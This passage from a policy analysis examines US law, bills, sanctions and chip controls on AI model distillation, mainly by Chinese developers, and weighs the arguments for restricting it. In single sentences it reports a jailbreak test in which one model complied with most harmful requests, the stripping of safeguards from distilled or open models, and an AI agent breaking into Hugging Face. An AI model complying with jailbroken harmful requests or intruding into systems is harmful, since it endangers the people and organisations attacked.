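Trade-secret law may offer model owners more protection. It covers valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. That might include a model's reasoning if the company deliberately hides it, but hardly the answers the company sells to the public. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 treats reverse engineering as lawful and misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret. A developer accused of distillation could argue that it only studied a product on sale, while the owner could point to false identities and attempts to get around its controls.

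The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids access to a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to access information don't break this law by using it for a forbidden purpose. An ordinary customer who trains a model on Claude's answers probably wouldn't break it either. A claim under the Act would be stronger against someone who uses a stolen API key or returns under another name after a ban. Anthropic says that reseller networks use stolen keys and payment cards, which would be illegal whatever the buyers did with the answers.

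Even where the law applies, a US court can do little to a company with few assets in the United States. The government has other tools, such as export controls and sanctions, but the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, doubts they would deter state-backed campaigns. It also notes that existing law provides no systematic way for the government and targeted companies to share intelligence, and no set process for identifying the companies responsible.

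### The White House memorandum and the bills in Congress

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent memorandum NSTM-4 to the heads of federal departments and agencies. He accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models, but he named no companies, according to Defense One (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) reports that the administration planned to promote information sharing among developers, help them detect unauthorised extraction, and work with them on ways to hold those responsible to account.

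Kratsios gave commercial and security reasons. According to ASIS International, he warned that distillation lets foreign developers release products that seem to perform comparably on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, and lets them strip out safety protections. His wording on benchmarks fits the evidence that distilled models can look better on some benchmarks than in general use. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called for further policy that includes specific ways to hold the companies accountable and is linked to policy on advanced chips.

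The main bill is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later by 43 votes to 0. It covers foreign entities of concern that extract capabilities from closed American models. FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, says it would create a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" and authorise sanctions against those responsible. The government could also place them on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that US exporters need a licence to supply with controlled goods.

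The bill would give the government time to investigate before it acts. PolicyRisk's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* describes an initial assessment with public consultations within 180 days and a report to Congress within 210 days. AI companies would get a confidential channel for sharing information with the Commerce Department. The sanctions would address a gap in contract law by letting the government punish a foreign developer without first showing that the developer had accepted anyone's terms.

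In July, *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) supported the aim of H.R. 8283 but asked for changes to protect legitimate research. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it.

Two other bills concern cooperation and technical standards. According to the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office, the first would give AI developers an affirmative defence when they cooperate in good faith on specified security risks, including distillation by foreign adversaries. An affirmative defence can defeat a legal claim even if the defendant did what the claim alleges. Current law protects companies that share information about cyberattacks, but gives no equivalent protection for sharing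 information about threats to AI models.

Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act on 22 October. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, the bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with companies to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. An agreed definition could be useful because the same pattern of requests might come from a competitor training a model or a researcher testing one.

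### Sanctions and chip controls

The US government can already impose some of the penalties in H.R. 8283. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" when Chinese firms carried out covert distillation that amounted to intellectual-property theft. Zhou found that by mid-October the government had put no developer of Chinese open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation.

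The restrictions that took effect are on computing power. A Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November covers certain overseas data centres that remotely rent large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China and other restricted jurisdictions. Some operators that already provide these services must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. The rule applies whether or not the customer has distilled another company's model.

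Congress has also given priority to chips. On 4 December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to add three bills to the annual defence legislation, all concerning China's access to advanced chips or the equipment to make them.

The measures below differ in whom they cover and in whether they carry any penalty.

| Measure | Who and what it covers | Penalty | Status |
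|---|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4 | Federal agencies, which are to help developers detect and report foreign campaigns | None specified | Issued 23 April 2026 |
| H.R. 8283 | Foreign entities of concern that extract capabilities from closed American models | Public listing, Entity List, sanctions | Passed committee in April; not law by mid-November |
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | AI developers that share information about threats | None; offers a legal defence | Proposed, July 2026 |
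| AI Cyber Defense Act | Voluntary standards for protecting American models | None | Referred to a House committee, October 2026 |
| Sanctions under existing powers | Chinese firms accused of covert distillation | Entity List, sanctions | Threatened in July; no Entity List action by mid-October |
| Rule on overseas data centres | Remote computing for companies in restricted countries, with or without distillation | Operators need permission to continue | In force since 19 November 2026 |

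Pistillo and Villalobos noted that the European Union's AI Act has no rule on distillation. A developer's duties under the Act are the same whether or not the owner of the teacher model permitted the distillation.

### China's position

China's commerce ministry says the American accusations have no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). China has also promised "countermeasures" if the United States uses the accusations as a pretext to contain China's AI industry. After Bessent's threat, China called on the United States to stop politicising technology and trade, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026).

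Chinese officials seem to have been more open to agreement in private. At meetings in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned that collecting model outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual-property theft. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique but said it was open to acting against cases of theft. The Chinese side made no firm commitments.

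In January, eight Chinese government agencies published a plan for AI in manufacturing, with guidance that supports distillation for industrial use. The government documents that Reuters reviewed contain no instruction to distil American models, and a factory could follow the plan by distilling an open Chinese model. Chinese developers have since asked the industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its outputs, according to one person familiar with the discussions. An official answer would matter more to them than American contract terms, because the ministry regulates them directly.

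### Unauthorised distillation and distillation in general

Whether the American proposals on distillation apply depends on who trains the student model and whether the teacher's owner agreed. H.R. 8283 concerns foreign entities distilling closed American models, so it wouldn't stop Google from distilling Gemini into Gemma or a start-up from learning from an open model. It also wouldn't apply between American companies, so if one trained on another's outputs without permission, the teacher's owner would still have to rely on its contract and existing law.

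A ban on all distillation from frontier models would be much broader. It would cover developers that distil their own models and customers that have permission, and it would have to apply to open weights that people have already downloaded. Governments that wanted to slow AI development through an international agreement would have reason to consider such a rule, because distillation improves a student model just as much when the teacher's owner consents. The American bills have the narrower purpose of protecting the lead of American developers, who could still distil their own models.

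## The arguments for and against restricting distillation

Governments could respond to distillation in three ways. They could add no special restriction and leave disputes to contracts and the existing laws on fraud and computer misuse. They could ban unauthorised distillation, so that every developer would need permission to train on the outputs of another developer's model. Or they could ban all distillation from the most capable models, even by the companies that own them.

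| Policy | Distilling one's own model | Distilling another's with permission | Distilling another's without permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special restriction | Allowed | Allowed | Depends on contracts and existing law |
| Ban on unauthorised distillation | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| Ban on all distillation from the most capable models | Banned | Banned | Banned |

The technology analyst Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, proposes a law that would stop AI companies from forbidding distillation in their terms of service, at least for American customers. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, would punish fraudulent access to a model but not the training that follows. Anthropic, however, wants Congress to make clear that "distillation attacks" are illegal. None of the three proposes a ban on all distillation.

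The case for a new restriction rests on four premises:

1. Distillation gives followers a material share of their capability.
2. Followers' faster progress does more harm than good.
3. A restriction would reduce distillation enough to matter.
4. The cost to legitimate uses would be smaller than the harm avoided.

### Premise 1: followers owe much of their capability to distillation

Anthropic said in February that Chinese developers' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. In November, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China made a similar finding about much of China's "apparent progress". That finding also covers American companies that supply training data to Chinese developers, which is separate from distillation.

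Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, also cites Chinese sources. An article in a state-owned outlet called distillation the "back door" that the country's AI developers depend on. A former ByteDance researcher said developers use it as a shortcut to avoid investing in their own data pipelines. These sources have less reason than Anthropic to exaggerate, but their statements don't show how much capability developers gain from distillation.

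Nathan Lambert thinks the benefit of distillation is real but uneven. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects, he estimated that the campaigns Anthropic reported in February gave Moonshot and MiniMax 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3, which he worked on, used a fine-tuning dataset of about 20 billion tokens, so the campaigns could have meaningfully improved the two companies' models. He still didn't consider distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese developers' post-training.

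One of his reasons is that a better teacher doesn't reliably make a better student. In the July podcast *Open models recap*, Lambert and Brand discussed the best open dataset for teaching models to reason. It came from QwQ-32B, an old model by then, and researchers who tried stronger teachers had not found a dependable way to improve on the dataset.

Thompson and Lambert disagree about how the value of distillation changes as reinforcement learning takes up more of training. Thompson thinks distillation becomes more valuable, because a follower can use a frontier model as a teacher instead of building its own training environments. Lambert replies that large runs involve millions of attempts by the student model, and that using a frontier model to grade them all would be extremely expensive and slow.

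The cost may be less of an obstacle than Lambert suggests. According to Stratechery, GPT-5.6 Sol costs $5 per million input tokens. If a run has 30 million attempts of 20,000 tokens each, Sol could read them all for $3 million, although long agent tasks would cost several times more. Speed and secrecy are bigger problems, because the job would take 30 million requests, more than Anthropic says Moonshot made between May and July. Writing the tasks takes far fewer requests than grading the attempts, and Anthropic says some developers used Claude for that. Followers can get some help with reinforcement learning from a closed model, but they still have to generate the student's attempts themselves.

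Sokhansanj also doubts the premise because DeepSeek, one of China's best developers, had by far the fewest exchanges with Claude in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic has since accused DeepSeek of millions of exchanges too, which weakens this argument. These counts also exclude anything DeepSeek collected from other models.

The premise is plausible if "material" means a several-fold saving in compute, which is Epoch AI's tentative estimate. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that followers could not build good models without distillation.

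### Premise 2: followers' faster progress does net harm

Anthropic's main concern is security. It warns that foreign developers could feed distilled capabilities into military, intelligence and surveillance systems, and that releasing distilled models openly would spread those capabilities further. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cites dozens of contracts, documented by the Jamestown Foundation, in which China's military bought systems built on DeepSeek's models. These contracts show that the military uses commercial AI, but not that distillation supplied the abilities it bought.

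The political scientist Jeffrey Ding questions how quickly such capabilities would matter. Anthropic says a government could deploy a new one in weeks. Ding replies in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that general-purpose technologies usually take decades to transform economies and armed forces. Electricity changed militaries gradually, mainly through communication, transport and logistics. One reader objected that Ding barely considers that AI might rapidly improve itself. His historical argument also applies better to logistics than to cyberattacks, which require little new equipment.

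The security argument fits poorly with a ban that covers only unauthorised distillation, because a dangerous capability is just as dangerous in a student whose developer had permission to train it. If danger is the reason to act, the rule should depend on what the student can do and who can get it, regardless of whether the teacher's owner gave permission.

Anthropic also argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep their teachers' safeguards. It cites a US government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly harmful requests that used a well-known jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of last year. But these figures compare developers, not training methods. A follower that acquired the same abilities without a teacher would also have to add its own safeguards, and anyone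 can remove the safeguards from an open model. Distillation makes this problem worse mainly by letting followers acquire the abilities sooner.

Close followers may also put pressure on leaders. Anthropic expects that a close race would push companies to release models without prudent safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate. Ding isn't convinced that a large American lead would be safer. He cites a mathematical model of an AI race by Armstrong and colleagues, in which each team knows only its own capability. In the model, adding teams increases the danger when capability is low but reduces it when capability is high. Restricting Chinese developers would also leave the rivalry between American companies in place. GPT-5.6 Sol came out about a month after Claude Fable 5, so OpenAI and Anthropic have reason to hurry even if every Chinese developer falls behind.

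Just Security makes an economic case for restricting distillation. American developers spend billions on training, and it is harder for them to recover the money through subscriptions and API sales, as they hope to, if a follower extracts their models' capabilities and gives the result away. In July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that Chinese open models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Mozilla's chief technology officer said cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks. However, OpenRouter gives a skewed picture of the market because, as Epoch AI notes, most Claude users probably don't go through it.

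Thompson thinks the leaders will be fine. Running a model costs money even when its weights are free, and he believes OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the lowest costs for frontier-quality work. In his view, Chinese models look cheap mainly because a shortage of computing power lets the leaders charge high prices. If he is right, followers threaten the leaders' profit margins more than their survival.

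Lower margins could still slow investment. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" for this reason. Lambert expects the same effect but welcomes it, arguing in Interconnects that slower progress at the frontier would give society more time to deal with new capabilities. Close followers may make leaders rush, but they may also leave them with less money to spend. Advocates of restriction who count both effects as harms have to explain why the frontier should move more slowly in the first case and faster in the second.

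Followers' progress also has direct benefits. Competition lowers prices, and businesses can adapt open models to their own work. Researchers depend on open models too. Lambert says much language-model research now uses small Qwen models, and Alibaba has trained some of these on GPT's output. Sokhansanj says lawful distillation can help prevent a few companies with the most compute and user data from dominating AI.

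Whether distillation should be restricted depends partly on what people would do with a longer lead. Anthropic gives the example of Firefox's developers, who fixed more security bugs in one month with access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected partners in April, than in all of 2025. Even a few months' lead could be valuable if defenders use it well. Lambert agrees that the best models should stay closed for several months before similar open ones appear, but he warns that heavy restrictions could mislead people into thinking the danger has passed.

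The premise is therefore most convincing for specific capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities, and only while defenders have access that attackers lack. It is much weaker for general coding, writing or customer service.

### The charge of hypocrisy

Many critics think AI companies are in no position to complain about distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and others trained their models on text and code that other people wrote, often without asking. After Anthropic's February announcement, Elon Musk accused the company of "stealing training data at massive scale". Thompson asks who distillation wrongs, since large language models are themselves distilled from the open internet. Ding makes a similar point about Anthropic's settlement with authors over pirated books.

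DSHR's Blog (2026) turns this into a legal argument. AI companies say that crawling other people's websites to train a model is fair use, a defence under US copyright law, so they can't easily argue that collecting answers from their own servers is illegal. Nick Vincent, writing after DeepSeek released R1, saw the same tension between demanding free use of training data and restricting the use of a model's outputs.

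Just Security concedes that American developers may have broken websites' terms of service, but gives three replies. First, the Chinese developers used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around access restrictions. Second, authors can sue American companies in American courts, but an AI company has little hope of enforcing a judgment in China. Third, the US government has its own interest in keeping extracted capabilities out of the Chinese military, whatever American companies did to train their models.

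These replies justify action against fraud and military use, but they don't show that a company should control what customers learn from the answers they buy. A start-up that distils Claude under its own name uses no false accounts, is within reach of US courts and has no link to China's military. The charge of hypocrisy still has force against restricting such a start-up. It is also a reason to treat both kinds of copying alike. Thompson's proposal would do this by making training on collected data fair use and stopping AI companies from forbidding distillation.

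### Premise 3: a restriction would reduce distillation enough to matter

According to Just Security, a Chinese developer that distils American models can expect to gain a lot and lose almost nothing. Blocking accounts doesn't change this, because resellers replace them within hours. Just Security therefore proposes penalties in three steps. The government would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. It would then create a sanctions programme that bars American cloud companies from selling them computing for AI training, and that also targets the resellers and the staff responsible. If the three developers still didn't stop, it would bar Americans from any dealings with them. Each step would include conditions for lifting the penalties.

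Thompson and Lambert both doubt that any measure can stop distillation, because it consists of asking a model questions and keeping the answers. Direct campaigns are easier to detect. Tom's Hardware notes that conversations bought from third parties are harder to control, since the buyer never contacts the model's owner. Listed companies can also evade the rules. Just Security reports that some Chinese technology companies set up new, unlisted subsidiaries within weeks of earlier penalties.

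Followers can also learn from models and data that penalties for API misuse don't affect. A developer that loses access to Claude can download Kimi K3 or another open model and see the full probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens, which Claude's API doesn't provide. People also post AI-written answers and code on the public web, where they end up in ordinary training data.

American law has limited force abroad, and the Chinese government supports distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry. The Straits Times reports that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing. Followers also need to do their own reinforcement learning. Distillation therefore isn't a complete substitute for building a model, and a follower with good training methods can keep improving after it loses access to the leading model.

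Supporters can reply that a restriction needn't be perfect. Thompson quotes the investors Dean Meyer and Konstantine Buhler, who expect enforcement to make large-scale distillation slower and more expensive for Chinese developers, but not to stop state-backed campaigns. The value of a restriction therefore depends on how long a partial loss of access to distillation would delay a follower.

### How long a follower would lose

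The delay follows from the formula introduced with the lag figures:

delay in months = 12 · ln D / ln g

D is the distillation factor, and g is the yearly growth in the follower's effective compute, which combines better methods with more computing power. Suppose that distillation is worth 4× in compute. If methods improve by 6× a year and computing power grows by 4×, effective compute grows by 24×. Losing distillation then costs the follower

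12 · ln 4 / ln 24 ≈ 5.2 months

If methods and compute together grow by only 3× a year, the same loss costs 15.1 months.

| Distillation factor | Delay at 24× a year | Delay at 6× a year | Delay at 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 months | 4.6 months | 7.6 months |
| 4 | 5.2 months | 9.3 months | 15.1 months |
| 8 | 7.9 months | 13.9 months | 22.7 months |

The calculation assumes that the follower loses every teacher at once and has no other way to get the same benefit. It applies the same factor to every capability and to the whole of training. It also assumes that the follower's methods keep improving and its compute keeps growing at the same rates as before. Under these assumptions, the follower loses the time only once and doesn't fall further behind its old schedule each year.

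Open models make the first assumption unrealistic. If a closed teacher is worth 4× and the best open one is still worth 2.5×, the follower loses only a factor of 1.6. The delay falls to 1.8 months at 24× growth and 5.1 months at 3×. If a tenth of the closed teacher's text provides most of the benefit, even a restriction that blocks 90% of it will cause only a small delay, so the amount of text blocked is a poor measure of success.

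Lambert thinks samples from a closed model gain a follower "a few months" in a specific domain. Under the formula, three months correspond to a distillation factor of 24^(3/12), or about 2.2, at 24× growth, and only 1.3 at 3× growth. Lambert and those who put the saving at 4× may therefore disagree by only a couple of months if followers improve quickly. If followers improve slowly, the disagreement is over whether a restriction would delay them by three months or by more than a year.

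Uncertainty about algorithmic progress affects the delay less than uncertainty about the distillation factor, D, provided that the follower's computing power grows quickly. With compute growing by 4× a year and D at 4, the delay is 8.0 months if methods improve by 2× a year and 4.5 months if they improve by 10×. Changing D from 2 to 8 triples the delay. A government would therefore learn more from a better measurement of D than from another estimate of the overall rate of progress. If the follower's compute didn't grow, both would matter about equally.

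The rate must exclude gains that come from better teachers, because the follower would lose those gains too. Suppose a researcher measures progress of 6× a year, but improving teachers account for a factor of 2. The follower's own methods then improve by only 3× a year. If its compute grows by 4× a year, its effective compute grows by 12×, and the delay is 6.7 months instead of 5.2. Failing to correct for distillation therefore makes a restriction look less effective than it would be.

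Anthropic hopes that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could together secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. If a follower that now trails by 5 months lost all its teachers, it would trail by about 10 months at 24× growth and about 20 months at 3× growth. Restricting distillation could therefore secure that lead on its own only if followers improve slowly and have no good open teachers.

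A restriction might even help followers in the long run. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert relays the investor Kevin Xu's argument that distillation is a crutch, and that developers who depend on it never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead. Without it, they might improve their own methods faster, but they would have to improve much faster to make up the loss soon. A follower that lost a factor of 4 and then doubled its yearly growth from 24× to 48× would need two years to reach where it would have been without the restriction. If its growth rose only to 32×, it would need almost five.

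### Premise 4: the costs to legitimate uses are smaller

A ban on all distillation from the most capable models would be expensive even for the leading developers, because they make many of their cheaper products by distilling their own flagship models. With a distillation factor of 4, they would need four times as much training compute to make an equally good small model without a teacher, or would have to sell a worse one. Customers would probably pay more, and fewer of them could run good models on their own machines.

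A ban on unauthorised distillation would spare those products but could still affect many American developers. Musk testified that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's technology and that AI companies generally distil one another's models. Lambert says the Olmo models learned from a mixture of open and closed models, and that most start-ups and research groups with fewer resources than xAI have very likely distilled from Claude, GPT or Gemini in some way.

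It can also be hard to say what counts as distillation. Lambert describes a developer that uses GPT to write training examples for a small model that converts PDFs into clean text. The developer then runs the small model on a huge collection of documents and trains a new language model on the result. GPT wrote none of the final training text, but it influenced how the documents were processed. A strict rule would require developers to trace several generations of data, and a vague one would expose them to lawsuits. Large companies could afford lawyers more easily than universities or small open-source groups could.

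Safety research would need an exemption too. Sokhansanj wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, to find out whether distillation materially improves dangerous capabilities and whether it transfers or removes safeguards. Researchers can't answer those questions well without distilling models and testing the students. If they needed permission from the company that owns the teacher, it could refuse a study that might embarrass it.

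Supporters of restriction can reply that a narrow law avoids most of these problems. Anthropic calls distillation a "widely used and legitimate training method", and the main House bill covers only foreign entities that distil closed American models, so an American university could continue as before. Lambert fears that policy won't stay this narrow, and that pressure on models derived from distillation could effectively ban Chinese open models in the United States. He estimates that replacing them with widely used American ones would take more than six months, during which researchers might leave the field or move to closed platforms.

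His concern is reasonable. The House committees' November report recommends barring Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The report examined the use of such models at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The recommended ban is much narrower than a national one, and the report also gives security reasons unrelated to distillation. But it shows how easily the debate over distillation merges with the debate over banning Chinese models.

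Limits on Chinese models can also make it harder to defend against cyberattacks. When an AI agent broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, the company's security team could not use American models to investigate because of their safeguards. The team instead ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 logs. Thompson and Lambert see the episode as a reason not to take such models away from American companies while attackers elsewhere can still use them.

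Sokhansanj's approach would have the smallest side effects. He would create no new property rights in model outputs and would instead target false identities and attempts to return after a ban. He warns that if Congress or the courts treated distillation itself as theft of trade secrets, American companies could use the same theory against one another. His proposal would be somewhat less effective, because it would do little about stored conversations or open teachers.

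Sanctions have different drawbacks. According to Just Security, the later steps would disrupt businesses and governments that have built Chinese AI into their work. China could also retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, and the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths itself. Sanctions would not be worth these risks for a two-month delay, but they might be if they delayed an especially dangerous capability by a year.

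### Alternatives to a restriction

The surest way to prevent distillation from a model is not to sell access to it. Anthropic did something close to this when it limited Mythos Preview to selected partners. Lambert argues that if distillation were an extreme risk, companies would offer their best models only inside their own products. He doubts that any leading developer will stop selling API access, because it would lose customers to rivals. Keeping a model private for a few months is more realistic, but honest customers and researchers couldn't use it during that time, and trailing developers could still distill the models that remain on sale.

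Unlike a ban, withholding does not depend on a foreign court or government. It can also be limited to the capabilities that worry people most. A company could sell a model for ordinary programming but release its ability to find vulnerabilities only to organisations that need it for defence. This would address the strongest part of the security argument and leave most distillation unrestricted. But a student model can combine ordinary programming skills into dangerous ones, so withholding will not completely prevent dangerous capabilities from spreading.

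Identity checks are meant to keep the model on sale while excluding particular buyers. They make false accounts more expensive and give companies better evidence if they go to court. But Anthropic's stricter checks on students, security researchers and start-ups put some of the burden on the people a careful restriction is supposed to protect. Checks work best if companies share what they find, because otherwise a reseller blocked by Anthropic can move to OpenAI. Sokhansanj suggests antitrust guidance or a new law to make such cooperation legally safe. The voluntary standards in the proposed AI Cyber Defense Act would be a milder step in the same direction.

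Chip controls reduce a follower's compute directly. In the formula above, cutting a follower's compute to a quarter has the same effect as removing a distillation factor of 4. Chips are also easier to control than text, and controlling them limits experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers as well as the final training run. Lambert therefore expects restrictions on chip sales to matter far more than restrictions on distillation. Anthropic points out that followers also need chips to distil effectively.

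Chip controls and restrictions on distillation reinforce each other. If a follower's methods improve 6× a year and chip controls cut the growth of its compute from 4× to 1.5× a year, its effective compute grows 9× a year instead of 24×. Losing a 4× gain from distillation would then set it back 7.6 months instead of 5.2. But chip controls also have gaps, since Chinese developers can rent computing abroad or obtain smuggled hardware. Ding adds that tighter controls could speed up China's own chip industry and make cooperation on AI safety harder.

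Under a licensing system, the teacher's owner would sell permission to train on its outputs. The owner could charge more for this use, limit it and require the student to pass safety tests before release. This would answer the complaint about lost investment better than a ban, because the follower would help to pay for the teacher. It would also give researchers and small companies a lawful way to distill, provided the price was low enough and the owner couldn't refuse merely to avoid competition. Licensing would do little about a developer that Anthropic won't sell to at all, or one that can learn almost as much from an open model for free.
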